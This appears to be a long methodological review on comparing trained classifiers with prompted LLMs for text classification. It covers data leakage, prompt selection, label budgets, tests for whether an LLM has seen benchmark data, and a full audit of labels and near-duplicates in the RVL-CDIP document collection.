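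A split by date usually changes the mix of classes as well. *Two Views, One Fix* (2026) reports that out-of-bounds writes make up less than 7% of the training set and more than 16% of the test set in Ding and colleagues' dataset. A lower score on newer texts can therefore come from the different class mix as well as from unfamiliar content. Recall for each class helps to distinguish these two causes.

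### Preprocessing and revealing marks

TF-IDF weights depend on how many texts contain each word, so computing them on all the data lets the test texts influence the features. This usually matters little, because no labels are involved. Selecting the words that best predict the label before splitting the data is far more serious, because it picks out words that predict the test labels only by chance. Shuffling the labels and rerunning the whole pipeline exposes this error, since a pipeline without it can't beat chance on shuffled labels. The shuffle does not detect steps that ignore the labels, so someone also has to read the code.

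Kanatov and colleagues disclose a mild case of leakage. They fitted their TF-IDF features on all the training texts before splitting them into folds to choose settings. The folds therefore shared a vocabulary, which may have affected the choice of settings, but neither step used the test set.

Markings can give away the label more directly. About 1% of the sampled Eclipse reports contain notes that someone added after filing, which a classifier would not have when a new report arrives. In scanned documents, a printed identification code can reveal the source and therefore the class. The list of options can also give away the label. CLINC150 has 150 classes of request, and one way to shorten the list is to offer each system only the correct class and its closest neighbours. Iqbal and colleagues trained a classifier on such lists alone, without the texts, and it picked the correct class 97.6%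 of the time, compared with 5% by chance. They then sorted the classes into fixed groups, so that every class in a group came with the same options.

### How better data changed vulnerability detection

Researchers who train models to find security flaws in program code had reported F1 scores above 60% on BigVul, a large public dataset. BigVul labels every function that a security fix changed as vulnerable, although many of these changes are incidental. Ding and colleagues cite an audit in which only 25% of its vulnerable labels were right, and they found exact copies of 12.7% of its vulnerable test functions in the training set. For their own dataset, PrimeVul, they used stricter labelling rules, which were 86% to 92% accurate in a manual check, removed the copies and split by date. The F1 scores (in %) were:

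| Trained on | Tested on | StarCoder2, a fine-tuned LLM | CodeBERT, an encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 68.3 | 62.9 |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 18.1 | 20.9 |

The detectors looked nearly usable on BigVul but not on PrimeVul, where the LLM also lost its lead over the encoder. F1 fell partly because fewer than 3% of PrimeVul's test functions are vulnerable, a smaller share than in BigVul. But the researchers also measured the share of vulnerable functions each detector missed when it could flag at most 0.5% of the harmless ones, a measure that does not depend on prevalence. StarCoder2 missed 69% on BigVul and 90% on PrimeVul, while CodeBERT missed 82% and 89%. The labels, copies and dates all changed at once, so their separate effects are unknown.

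They also prompted GPT-4 to label pairs made up of a vulnerable function and its repaired version. It labelled both functions correctly in 12.9% of the pairs, compared with 1% to 3% for the fine-tuned open models and 22.7% for random guessing. The models did worse than guessing because they usually gave both versions the same label. F1 can be high despite this failure. In *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal*, Kaniewski, Krämer and colleagues (2026) report that Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 of 67% on such pairs in one set-up but labelled no pair correctly, because it called nearly every function vulnerable.

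Later work supports the criticism of the older data. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *VulValidate*, had an LLM agent rebuild the historical programs and try to trigger each reported flaw. The agent confirmed 57% of the 35,849 vulnerable labels in BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul combined, overturned 19%, and left most of the rest undecided. Without retraining, five trained detectors scored 4 to 27 F1 points lower on the corrected BigVul labels than on the original ones.

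The low scores for LLMs have not lasted. In *SBVUL* (2026), a method built on Claude Opus 5.5 got about 40% of the PrimeVul pairs right. By then PrimeVul had been public for more than two years, so the model may have been trained on it. *From Lab to Reality* (Lu and Lagaisse, 2025) avoided that risk by using 200 flaws disclosed from May 2025 onwards, after the release of every LLM it tested. Two trained detectors and four open LLMs did poorly on these flaws, but a fair test of a current LLM would need newer ones.

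### Choosing a prompt without the test set

Choosing a prompt, a threshold or a set of few-shot examples by its test score inflates the LLM's result.

The size of the error can be estimated. Suppose k prompts are equally accurate in the stream, and for any two of them, a share q of the n test items is discordant. By luck alone, the best score will exceed the true accuracy by about

E × √(q / 2n)

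where E is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution: 1.16 for 5 prompts, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. With q = 0.10, the excess in percentage points is:

| Prompts tried | 500 test items | 2,000 test items |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.3 |

With 500 test items, choosing the best of twenty prompts by test score would make a tie with the baseline look like a lead of nearly two points. If the developer chooses the prompt by validation score instead, only the validation score is inflated.

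Real differences between prompts can be much larger, so an LLM's developer should try several. On financial news, Iqbal and colleagues got a macro-F1 of 63.5% from the small LLM Qwen3.5-4B in one prompt format and 73.1% and 72.2% in two others. A related Typed Decision Model, Tev1-4B, had been trained on the first format. Tev1-4B led Qwen by 10 points in that format, but by only 0.4 when Qwen had its best format. The researchers note that they had picked Qwen's best format on the test set, which favours Qwen.

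The same mistake occurs with encoders. Kanatov and colleagues' script scored CodeBERT on the test set after each of three training rounds and kept the best version. The scores were 0.478, 0.526 and 0.532. Because the last version was the best, a fixed plan of three rounds would have produced the same result.

Few-shot examples can reveal test labels to an LLM if the training set contains copies of test items. A program that picks examples by searching the training set for the labelled texts most similar to each test item will find any copy of that item and put its label in the prompt. The training set therefore has to be free of such copies even if only a prompted LLM uses it.

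### Equal budgets and learning curves

Validation labels take as much work to produce as training labels, so a fair comparison counts both. If 500 labelled texts are used to choose a zero-shot prompt, the classical baseline should also get 500 labels for training and validation combined. In a test by Iqbal and colleagues with 100 training labels for financial sentiment, the encoder DeBERTa reached a macro-F1 of 64.3% when the full validation set of 775 texts guided its settings, but 51.0% when 20 of the 100 labels had to serve for validation. The second version also trained on fewer texts and under a different schedule, so the validation set does not explain the whole difference.

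Both developers should also get the same number of tries, for instance 20 prompts for the LLM and 20 combinations of training settings for the baseline. The number of tries is a crude measure of effort, because rewriting a prompt can take an afternoon and changing a learning rate takes seconds. But tries are easy to log, and readers can check the log to see if one system got 50 tries while the other was run only with its default settings.

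A comparison at a single budget can still mislead, since a trained system improves with more labels and a zero-shot one does not. A learning curve plots the score against the number of training labels and shows where the trained system overtakes. Iqbal and colleagues trained three systems on growing subsets of five datasets and recorded when each one clearly beat the untrained Jev on macro-F1:

| Dataset | Classes | DeBERTa | TF-IDF regression | Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned |
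|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 3 | 100–250 labels | 500–1,000 | 100 or fewer |
| Financial sentiment | 3 | 250–500 | Never | 100 or fewer |
| Question types | 6 | 1,000–2,500 | Never | 500–2,500 |
| Voice commands (HWU64) | 64 | 2,500–5,000 | Never | 500–2,500 |
| Requests (CLINC150) | 150 | Never | Never | 500–2,500 |

"Never" means not even with the full training set, which has 14,939 texts for CLINC150. Someone with 1,000 labelled texts would choose DeBERTa for hate speech and Jev for voice commands. Jev was weakest on hate speech, so DeBERTa had a lower score to beat there, and the datasets with many classes have fewer examples per class. On the last two datasets, every system also chose only among the roughly 20 classes in the correct group, which may have affected the systems unequally.

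These curves used the full validation sets. When the researchers drew the validation labels from each budget instead, the ranges for DeBERTa and the TF-IDF regression stayed the same, but fine-tuned Qwen only matched Jev on CLINC150. A developer can plot a similar curve by training the baseline on a quarter, half and all of the available labels. If the score is still rising steeply at the end, more labelling could change the result.

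### A sealed final test

Every look at the test scores can influence the next decision, even if nobody means to tune on them. A developer who reads the LLM's test errors, adds a sentence to the prompt and runs the test again has turned the test set into a second validation set. The safest arrangement is for someone outside the project to hold the test labels. The developers submit both systems' predictions once, after finalizing the prompt, the model version, the thresholds and the rule for handling unusable answers.

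*Trusting the Tool* (2026) applies this separation to a study that only prompts LLMs. It used one set of PrimeVul pairs to study how LLMs respond to reports from code-checking programs, a second to develop better ways of presenting those reports, and a third to test them. The researchers did not inspect the second or third set until they needed it, and no function appears in more than one set. Because they trained no model, they could take the 300 test pairs from PrimeVul's training split.

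Iqbal and colleagues recorded hashes of their code, settings and planned tests before the final runs, so others can check for later changes. They made one amendment after the first predictions came in, and disclosed both this and some earlier checks on test data.

The scoring program needs testing before anyone opens the test set. The Eclipse study grew out of a master's thesis whose scoring program added one invented correct prediction to the LLMs' results for every four real predictions. That would turn an accuracy of 53% into 62%. Kanatov and colleagues recomputed every score from the stored predictions. Running the program on a made-up file with a known number of errors would have exposed the fault in minutes.

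If such a fault appears only after the test, the developer can fix it, rescore the stored predictions and publish both results. If the test leads someone to change a prompt or retrain the baseline, the new version needs to be tested on new items, for example a sample from the following month.

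## Testing whether the LLM has seen the test data

A developer can keep test items out of the baseline's training set and the prompt, but cannot control what an LLM trained on before its release. Several checks can reveal that an LLM has seen the test items, but none can rule it out when the LLM's training data is secret.

### Four kinds of exposure

| What the LLM trained on | Example | Likely effect on the comparison |
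|---|---|---|
| The text alone | A product review on the shop's own page | Often small, unless the page also shows the answer, such as a star rating |
| The text with its label | The dataset's file on a download site | Raises the LLM's score on those items |
| A paraphrase with the answer | A rewritten copy in a set of training exercises | Also raises the score, but a search for identical wording misses it |
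| Other items from the same dataset | The public training set | Teaches the LLM the label names, the format and the annotation conventions |

The last kind is the hardest to judge. The baseline also learns the conventions from the training set, so the comparison on the public dataset is fairer. But the LLM is no longer zero-shot, and its score will overstate how well a prompt would work on a private dataset with different conventions.

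This effect can be as large as that of seeing the test items themselves. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open LLM Olmo 3 on copies of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, whether the copies were exact or rewritten. Training on texts that only resembled the items barely changed accuracy. On MBPP, a set of programming exercises, training on exact copies raised accuracy by 17 points on the copied half and 9 on the other. Comparing the two halves to look for contamination would have revealed nothing on MuSR and only part of the effect on MBPP.

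### Searching the training data

Searching the training data gives the most direct evidence, but only a few developers publish it. Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data. They used embeddings to find the closest matches for each test item, then had an LLM judge whether each match was equivalent to the item. One training dataset contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the logic puzzles in the benchmark ZebraLogic. Every MBPP exercise had at least one equivalent in the data they searched.

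Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced several filters published by developers, and none removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. A developer's statement that it removed test data from the training data is therefore only weak reassurance. The study's own search also missed some duplicates, because it covered only a small part of the pretraining data and the LLM judge overlooked up to 30% of one type.

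Searching the training data can also correct a published training cutoff. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) searched OLMo-2's training data for the US central bank's policy documents. The latest one found was from November 2022, a year before the model's stated cutoff.

For closed LLMs, some researchers search the web for the test items. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) does this and compares accuracy on the items found with accuracy on the rest. Items found on the web may not have been in the training data, and the two groups may differ in difficulty.

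### Completion and recognition tests

In a completion test, the LLM receives the beginning of an item and must supply the rest. If it reproduces a long, unpredictable passage word for word, it has almost certainly seen the text. Failing the test is much weaker evidence that it hasn't. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues, 2025) asked five open LLMs to complete 250 rows of Adult, a well-known census dataset, and none reproduced any of them.

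Silvestri and colleagues then used an easier recognition test, in which they hid a fifth of the values in each row and offered five possible completions, only one of them genuine. All five LLMs now did significantly better than random guessing on Adult. The test found signs of exposure in four of eight public datasets. It found none for Mushroom, a dataset from 1981, but they warn that their method can be used to show that contamination is present, "but never to show its absence".

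A positive result from this test is also open to doubt, because any significant improvement over random guessing counts as contamination. An LLM that knows husbands are men can complete some census rows without having seen the file. Arunkumar and colleagues showed that chance can be a misleading reference. They gave LLMs only a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter had exceeded 2%. A model trained only on text from before 2012 had an AUC of 0.60 for the quarters from 2012 to 2024, although it could not have known the answers. They therefore compared each LLM with models that cannot have seen the outcomes. Six of seven modern LLMs did significantly better than one such model.

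Silvestri and colleagues also disguised the column names and values, and the LLM's accuracy on their Titanic passenger data fell sharply. This is consistent with the LLM having memorized the dataset, but the disguise also removes clues the LLM needs to apply general knowledge.

*The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) reports that a completion test detected contamination in models trained on the original test items but did much worse on models trained on paraphrases of them.

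Wrong labels in a classification dataset offer another clue. If an LLM repeats many arbitrary label errors and equally strong LLMs don't, it has probably seen the labels. The errors have to be arbitrary because LLMs can make the same plausible mistake without having seen the labels.

### Membership tests

Membership tests use the probabilities that an LLM assigns to the tokens in a test item. Min-K% Prob, for example, averages the log-probabilities of the 20% of tokens that the LLM rated least likely. A text the LLM was trained on should contain fewer very unlikely tokens, so its average should be higher. Many commercial services don't return the probabilities needed for this test.

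Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, measured how well such tests work. They used pairs of LLMs that differ only in whether test items were in the training data. On three benchmarks, five tests gave these results:

| Copies of each item in the training data | AUC for telling seen items from unseen ones |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52–0.56 |
| 16 | 0.66–0.79 |
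| 64 or 256 | 0.97–1.00 |

The five tests barely beat guessing on items that the LLM had seen once, and one of them had the advantage of using the clean twin model as a reference.

When a membership test is applied to old and new texts, old test items can also score as if they were in the training data just because they are written like other texts from their time. Arunkumar and colleagues found that membership scores sorted central-bank documents by period and type. Among documents of the same type and year, Min-K% Prob did not separate those in the training data from the rest.

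Further training can make contamination harder to detect. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLMs on benchmark questions with worked answers and then applied reinforcement learning. After the reinforcement learning, the detectors performed worse, but the benchmark scores stayed inflated. When the fine-tuning on benchmark questions was the last stage of training, almost all the detectors performed close to chance.

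A different test examines the dataset as a whole. Opoku and Banahene (2026) explain in *CleanScore* that an LLM trained on a dataset's file may assign the items a higher probability in their published order than in a shuffled one. Oren and colleagues turned this into a test with a guaranteed false-positive rate. It suits classification datasets that people download as a single file, but it also needs the LLM's probabilities.

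Even if a test identifies the exposed items, dropping them may not correct the score. Suppose an LLM gets 80% of 700 unseen items right and 95% of 300 exposed ones, but would have got only 60% of those 300 right without exposure. Its measured accuracy is 84.5%, and dropping the exposed items lowers this to 80%, but its accuracy on all 1,000 items without exposure would have been 74%. Wei and colleagues show that this bias arises when the exposed items are harder than the rest, and that correcting it requires an estimate of how the LLM would have done on them without exposure.

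### Rewording the items

Another check, which requires only the LLM's answers, is to reword the test items and see if the LLM does worse. To measure how much this check can detect, Opoku and Banahene fine-tuned four LLMs on the original wording of 100 arithmetic problems. Accuracy rose by 25 points on that wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the LLMs had never seen, relative to problems left out of the fine-tuning. The check detects only the 6-point difference, so they estimate that it misses 76% of the effect (95% interval 50% to 113%).

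They also audited five open LLMs on two public benchmarks and found no advantage for the original wording. In four of the ten comparisons, the upper limit on this advantage was about 5 points or less. If only a quarter of the effect is visible, the total advantage could still be as large as about 20 points. That conversion assumes that ordinary pretraining behaves like their fine-tuning, which may not be true.

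Rewording can also cause false alarms by making items harder. Opoku and Banahene cite clean models that scored about 21 points higher on one benchmark's original items than on paraphrases. A bag-of-words classifier can't serve as a control here, because rewording changes the words it depends on.

### Comparing old data with new data

Test items newer than the LLM cannot have been in its training data. But a lower score on new items than on old ones does not prove that the LLM memorised the old answers, because new items can be harder or easier. In *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework* (2026), GPT-5 extracted 86.7% of fields correctly from news documents published after its cutoff, compared with 80.0% for the full set. The newer documents came mostly from major outlets with a uniform layout, which probably made them easier.

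How the questions are built can also affect the result. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) used programming problems on which LLMs did worse when the problems dated from after their training cutoffs, and found that this decline disappeared once an LLM had rewritten the problems. The rewriting may have hidden memorised answers, or the decline may have had some other cause.

Another option is to hold the items fixed and instead compare LLMs with earlier and later training cutoffs. This often fails because no suitable LLM is available. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) covered 12 models and 11 benchmarks, and for 9 of the benchmarks every model was recent enough to have seen the items.

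A classical baseline offers a way to separate difficulty from memory. If it cannot have memorised either set, the fall in its score shows how much harder the new items are. The difference-in-differences is

estimated advantage from exposure = (LLM's old score − LLM's new score) − (baseline's old score − baseline's new score)

Suppose the LLM falls from 92% to 84% and the baseline from 88% to 85%. The LLM has lost 8 points and the baseline 3, so the estimate is 5 points. This is also the change in the LLM's lead, which went from +4 to −1. If each set has n items and exactly one of the two systems is correct on a share q of them, the standard error is roughly √(2q/n). With 1,000 items per set and q = 0.20, the standard error is 2 points and the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 9, so the estimate is still rough even with 2,000 labelled items in total.

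The calculation assumes that, without exposure, both systems would have lost the same number of points. Several things can break this assumption:

- If the baseline trained only on old texts, it may do worse on new ones because topics and vocabulary have changed. Its larger fall would then hide some of the LLM's advantage from exposure. It needs equally many training labels from each period.
- If the annotation conventions changed, the retrained baseline learns the new ones, while the LLM still has the old prompt. The LLM's larger fall would then look like lost memory.
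- An encoder may have read the old texts in pretraining, so a bag-of-words classifier is the safer control, provided that its training set contains no copies of the test items.
- If one system is close to 100% on the old items, equal increases in difficulty need not cost both systems the same number of points.

### TabLens

Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Do You Even Need More Data?*, which introduces the TabLens benchmark. The task is to assign each row of a table to one of two classes, such as patients with and without diabetes. They tested zero-shot LLMs on 24 established public datasets and 8 published after October 2024. They compared the LLMs with TabPFN-3 Plus, a table classifier pretrained on synthetic data and given 16 labelled rows from each dataset.

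TabPFN's average AUC fell from 0.772 on the old datasets to 0.695 on the new ones, and the LLMs' averages fell by similar amounts. Grushina and colleagues therefore conclude that the LLMs' scores fell because the new datasets were harder, not because the LLMs had memorized the old ones.

The paper gives two sets of averages for the old datasets, however, and in the second TabPFN falls only from 0.736 to 0.693. The difference-in-differences depends on which set one uses:

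| System | Fall, first set | Beyond TabPFN's fall | Fall, second set | Beyond TabPFN's fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 Plus | 0.077 | | 0.043 | |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.061 | −0.016 | 0.067 | +0.024 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.076 | −0.001 | 0.042 | −0.001 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.043 | −0.034 | 0.032 | −0.011 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.048 | −0.029 | 0.021 | −0.022 |

Only GPT-4o-mini changes sign, and an advantage of 0.024 would be small. But with only eight new datasets, a single dataset can shift the average a lot. GPT-4o-mini had an AUC of 0.995 on a dataset about telling giant stars from dwarf stars, and without it the average on the new datasets would fall from 0.664 to 0.617. That dataset's features resemble those in the Hipparcos star catalogue from the 1990s, so the new file may contain old measurements. The researchers also replaced every AUC below 0.5 with 1 minus its value, which makes systems with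 no skill look slightly better than chance and can hide part of a fall in AUC.

They also asked the LLMs to identify the 24 old datasets and then to fill in missing cells. The results suggested possible leakage for two datasets, Adult and a set of phone customers. The lack of such signs for the other 22 is only weak evidence that they are clean. On a breast-cancer dataset, Qwen3-14B filled in 1% of the cells correctly, whereas random draws from each column would have got 38% right. An LLM that does so much worse than guessing has probably misunderstood the task or its format, so its failure is little evidence of what it has or hasn't memorized.

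TabLens therefore found no sign of selective memory, but it could easily have missed a moderate amount. It also tested small or older LLMs on tables, not free text.

### Replacing exact values in the crossover benchmark

Ding (2026), in *Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model*, asked how many labelled rows a classifier needs to overtake a prompted LLM. In a university course, 126 students tested the small LLMs GPT-4.1 nano and mini on 18 public business datasets. Ding combined their results with learning curves for classical models, which follow

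error(N) = a × N^(−b) + c

where N is the number of training rows. If the LLM's error is e, the curves cross at

N* = (a / (e − c))^(1/b)

In 86% of 70 comparisons, the trained model overtook the LLM's best configuration with the labels already available.

Exposure to the test data could shift this crossover considerably. With a = 0.8, b = 0.5 and c = 0.10, the classical baseline overtakes an LLM with an error of 0.22 after about 44 labels. If exposure lowers the LLM's error to 0.18, the crossover moves to 100 labels. Changes to the prompt can have a similar effect. When Ding asked the LLM for a probability instead of a class on ten datasets, the median improvement in AUC was 0.04.

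Ding first looked for exposure by checking whether the LLMs did better on the most famous datasets, and found no relationship. Ding then replaced each number in six datasets with its decile, so the LLM received a digit from 0 to 9 instead of the exact value. The LLM's performance fell close to chance on the datasets where it had done better before. A logistic regression trained on the same deciles lost at most 0.09 in AUC, so the deciles still contained most of the information needed.

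One would expect this if the LLM had memorised the original rows. But exact values also let an LLM apply general knowledge. It may associate a blood sugar of 190 with diabetes but have no information about what the top decile means in a particular dataset. The logistic regression learned what the deciles meant from labels that the LLM never received. Its performance shows that the task remained solvable, but not how an LLM without exposure to the data would have done.

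Binning also hurt the LLM more on the famous datasets, by 0.25 (95% interval 0.14 to 0.35). Those were the datasets on which the LLM had beaten chance, so its performance had further to fall. Ding therefore does not claim that the LLM memorised the data. The main result does not depend on memorisation, since exposure to the test data would have helped the LLM and most trained models overtook it anyway.

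### Naive Bayes and the financial tweets

Sada, Mishin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs or Naive Bayes?*, draw a stronger conclusion about contamination. They trained a version of naive Bayes on up to about 11,000 labelled texts per public benchmark and compared it with LLMs, with these accuracies (in %):

| Dataset | Naive Bayes | Qwen3.6-27B, zero-shot | Qwen3.6-27B, few-shot | Qwen3.5-397B, zero-shot |
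|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews, 2 classes | 88.2 | 97.8 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| AG News, 4 topics | 89.1 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 84.8 |
| 20 Newsgroups, 20 topics | 71.2 | 71.8 | 73.8 | 66.4 |
| Financial tweets, 3 classes | 81.7 | 73.0 | 70.6 | 63.6 |

The LLMs won clearly only on the Amazon reviews, which have been public for years. Sada and colleagues suspected that memorization had helped, so they added financial tweets, which had a lower risk of contamination. On the tweets, Naive Bayes beat the zero-shot 27B model by 8.7 points (p = 0.002). They conclude that the LLM's advantage in sentiment classification reverses "once contamination risk is reduced".

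The 27B model lost 24.8 points between the reviews and the tweets, and naive Bayes lost 6.5, a difference-in-differences of 18.3 points. That gap can't be attributed to exposure alone, because the two datasets differ in many other ways.

The tweets and their labels are also public on the dataset site Hugging Face. Sada and colleagues reply, correctly, that any exposure would have raised the LLMs' scores, so it cannot explain why they lost. The tweet results are therefore reasonable evidence that a trained naive Bayes can beat these prompts, but not that the LLMs' memory of the test data produced the result on the Amazon reviews.

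The tasks also differ. The reviews are positive or negative, while the tweets are bearish, bullish or neutral, and whoever labelled the tweets had to decide how much bad news makes one bearish. Naive Bayes could learn that boundary from the training labels, but the LLM had to guess it from the prompt and at most five examples. If most tweets are neutral, naive Bayes also benefited from learning that share. A gap of this size can arise without contamination, as it did on the convention-heavy tasks in TDM-Gauntlet. The prompt format might also matter, as it did when Iqbal and colleagues tried several on financial news.

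Sada and colleagues describe the tweets as a "zero-label" setting in which naive Bayes still wins, but naive Bayes needs labelled examples to classify anything. They are comparing a classifier that has a training set with an LLM that has almost no labels.

The largest LLM did worse than the 27B model on three of the four datasets, which the researchers attribute partly to overlong answers. On 20 Newsgroups, its weighted F1 was 70.3%, well above its accuracy of 66.4%, which can happen when some answers match none of the classes. Some of its errors may therefore be formatting failures.

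The systems' scores also come from different numbers of items. On the three main datasets, the LLMs classified 500 test items, while naive Bayes classified the full test set of 2,000 or 7,532. For AG News, the paper's main table reports an accuracy of 89.1% for naive Bayes, but a passage on combining the two systems reports 85.6% for naive Bayes and 88.8% for the LLM. The lower naive Bayes figure is probably for the 500 shared items. The reported p-value of 0.07 supports this, because a gap between 85.6% and 89.0% is 17 of 500 items, and McNemar's test then gives p = 0.07 if there are about 88 discordant items. If the accuracies were almost equal, the test could not give so low a p-value.

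If this reading is right, the LLM led by about 3 points on the same AG News items, and the paper's headline tie comes from comparing different samples. The lack of a significant difference does not establish a tie either. With 500 items, and one classifier right and the other wrong on 18% of them, a paired test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap exceeds about 5 points.

A better test of whether the LLM has seen the Amazon test data would use Amazon reviews posted after the LLM's release. Star ratings could supply the labels, as they did for the original data. If the LLM's lead of almost 10 points shrank on the new reviews while naive Bayes, retrained on recent reviews, performed about as well as before, the LLM's exposure to the original test data would be a plausible cause.

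### Keeping the next test set unseen

Developers choosing a classifier for their own messages can often avoid testing on data the LLM has seen. Private customer emails were probably never on the public web, so a fresh sample of them is safer than any benchmark. Items collected after the LLM's release are safer still, though reviewers should check them for form letters, quotations and news copy that were public earlier. The developer should record when each text first appeared, because a recently created file can contain older text.

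The labels need more protection than the texts. Keeping them on a separate server and returning only total scores stops other people from copying them into a training set. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that fully private benchmarks make independent checks harder. A compromise is to publish the codebook, a few sample items and both systems' scores, and let an outside auditor see the rest.

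Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing test items as an LLM's internal numerical states. Other LLMs could answer from these states but could not easily train on them. This would not work for the comparisons discussed here, because a bag-of-words classifier needs the text.

If the items must be public, each file can include a canary string, a long random code that occurs nowhere else. LLM developers can then search for the code and exclude the file from training. If an LLM can later reproduce the code, its training data included at least one page that contained it. The protection fails if developers don't filter for the code or if someone copies the items without it. Wei and colleagues instead use "canaries" to mean test items that an LLM's developer deliberately inserts into the training data. As few as ten may be enough to calibrate a membership test, but only the developer can insert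 them.

Testing an LLM through a commercial service also discloses the test texts to the provider. Before the first call, the developer should check the terms for their own account to see how long the provider keeps inputs and whether it may train on them. Zero-shot prompts disclose the texts without their labels, but someone who pastes the LLM's mistakes and the correct answers into a chat to ask what went wrong discloses the labels too. Running an open-weight LLM on the developer's own machines avoids disclosing either the texts or the labels.

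Every test set should also have a refresh date. A sensible rule is to draw a new sample whenever the comparison includes an LLM whose training cutoff is later than the items' first disclosure. Al-Lawati and colleagues note that changing the test set takes work and makes results hard to compare over time. Running the previous LLM and the baseline on both the old and new samples links the two samples and gives the four scores needed for a difference-in-differences analysis.

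## One benchmark audited in full: the RVL-CDIP document collection

Wrong labels, repeated items and revealing marks can all occur in the same dataset, and repairing one can change the effect of another. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) measured all three problems in 400,000 scanned pages. They then repaired the problems one at a time and together, and scored trained and zero-shot systems after each repair.

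Harley and colleagues introduced RVL-CDIP in 2015, taking its pages from about seven million documents that American tobacco companies had released because of lawsuits. Each page has one of 16 labels, such as letter, memo, invoice or resume, and the categories are about equal in size. The standard split has 320,000 training, 40,000 validation and 40,000 test pages. Of 34 papers that Larson and Leach surveyed, 23 tested document classification on this collection alone, and the highest reported accuracy is 98.8%. *Multimodal Approaches for Visually-Rich Document Type Classification* (2026) uses the full test set.

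*Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Document Image Classification with Vision Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment by Scius-Bertrand and colleagues that compared prompted and trained models on a small subset of the collection. GPT-4 classified 69.9% of the pages correctly from their text and images, while Mistral's accuracy rose from 45.4% to 83.4% after fine-tuning on 1,600 pages. Part of Mistral's lead may come from errors in the labels, which a model can learn during fine-tuning.

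### Two years of checking labels

Harley and colleagues published no definitions of the categories, and no record remains of who assigned the labels. Larson and Leach therefore wrote their own criteria, starting by reading 1,000 training pages from each category. When two categories contained the same kind of page, they often assigned it to the one where it was more common. For example, cheques made up 8.8% of the "budget" pages and 3.8% of the "invoice" pages, so they assigned cheques to "budget".

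Seven student volunteers then spent about two years checking all 400,000 pages. Each batch contained 1,000 pages from a single category, and the volunteers marked whether each page met that category's criteria. The project lead re-examined every "no" and "unsure" but only a sample of the "yes" answers. In a test on 1,500 pages from five categories, Fleiss's kappa was 0.74.

| Result of the review | All pages | Letters | Resumes |
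|---|---|---|---|
| No category fits | 5.2% | 15.3% | 1.5% |
| A different category is right | 3.8% | 15.5% | 0.0% |
| Several categories fit | 1.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| All label errors | 10.5% | 31.3% | 1.5% |

The true error rate under these criteria is probably higher. The volunteers knew the recorded label, which may have made them more willing to accept it, and the lead could catch a correct label flagged as an error more easily than an error the volunteers had missed.

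Different criteria would also give a different rate. Of the 3,878 letters that received a new label, 3,253 became memos, and the auditors say in their criteria that the boundary between the two is often unclear. They wrote those criteria years after the pages were labelled, so the original annotators may have labelled some of the 10.5% correctly by their own rules. The same group has also estimated the error rate at 8.1%, based on a sample, in *On Evaluation of Document Classification using RVL-CDIP* (2023), and at 12% in *Revising RVL-CDIP* (Larson, Nagy and colleagues, 2026).

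Larson and Leach also used the review to test confident learning, which looks for wrong labels using a classifier trained on the same labels. Across eleven trained models, the method found only 10.5% to 22.8% of the test labels that the review had marked as wrong or unsure. It found the fewest with LayoutLMv3, the most accurate of the eleven, as one would expect if that model had learned the errors best.

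### Searching for near-duplicates

Two scans of the same page differ in noise and alignment, so comparing hashes misses many copies. Larson and Leach also wanted to find pairs that use the same form or circular letter with different details filled in. Their search had three steps:

1. An image model called CLIP computes an embedding of every page. For each test page, a program picks the ten training pages with the most similar embeddings.
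2. A second program counts how many small visual details match between the two pages, and a third compares their text.
3. The pair counts as a near-duplicate if at least 100 details match and the text similarity is at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They chose the thresholds using 1,472 pairs they had judged by hand, 403 of which were true matches. On these pairs, precision was 100% and recall 82.9%. The recall may be too high, because it was measured on the same pairs used to set the thresholds and does not count matches that the first step missed.

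The search found a near-duplicate in the training set for 35.2% of the test pages, so the true share is at least that high. The share was 82.2% for specifications, 68.8% for invoices and 2.0% for file folders. The overall share for the validation set was almost the same, at 35.4%, so the repeats are spread throughout the collection and a new random split would not remove them. Shared forms, like customers' form letters, make the test too easy only if the same forms will not appear when the classifier is in use.

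### What the repairs did to the scores

Larson and Leach tested three kinds of trained system that matter here: a linear support vector machine on TF-IDF features, BERT, and LayoutLMv3, an encoder that uses the words, their positions and the page image. The zero-shot systems include SigLIP, which matches images with short captions, the Typed Decision Model Jev and the LLM Llama 4 Maverick. They received the category names without definitions. The accuracies (in %) were:

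| System | Original test | Mislabelled pages removed | Labels corrected | Labels corrected, retrained | Near-duplicates removed | All repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear text classifier | 88.9 | 93.0 | 91.2 | 93.4 | 84.7 | 90.3 |
| BERT | 92.3 | 95.3 | 93.1 | 95.7 | 89.4 | 93.4 |
| LayoutLMv3 | 94.8 | 97.2 | 94.6 | 97.5 | 93.0 | 96.5 |
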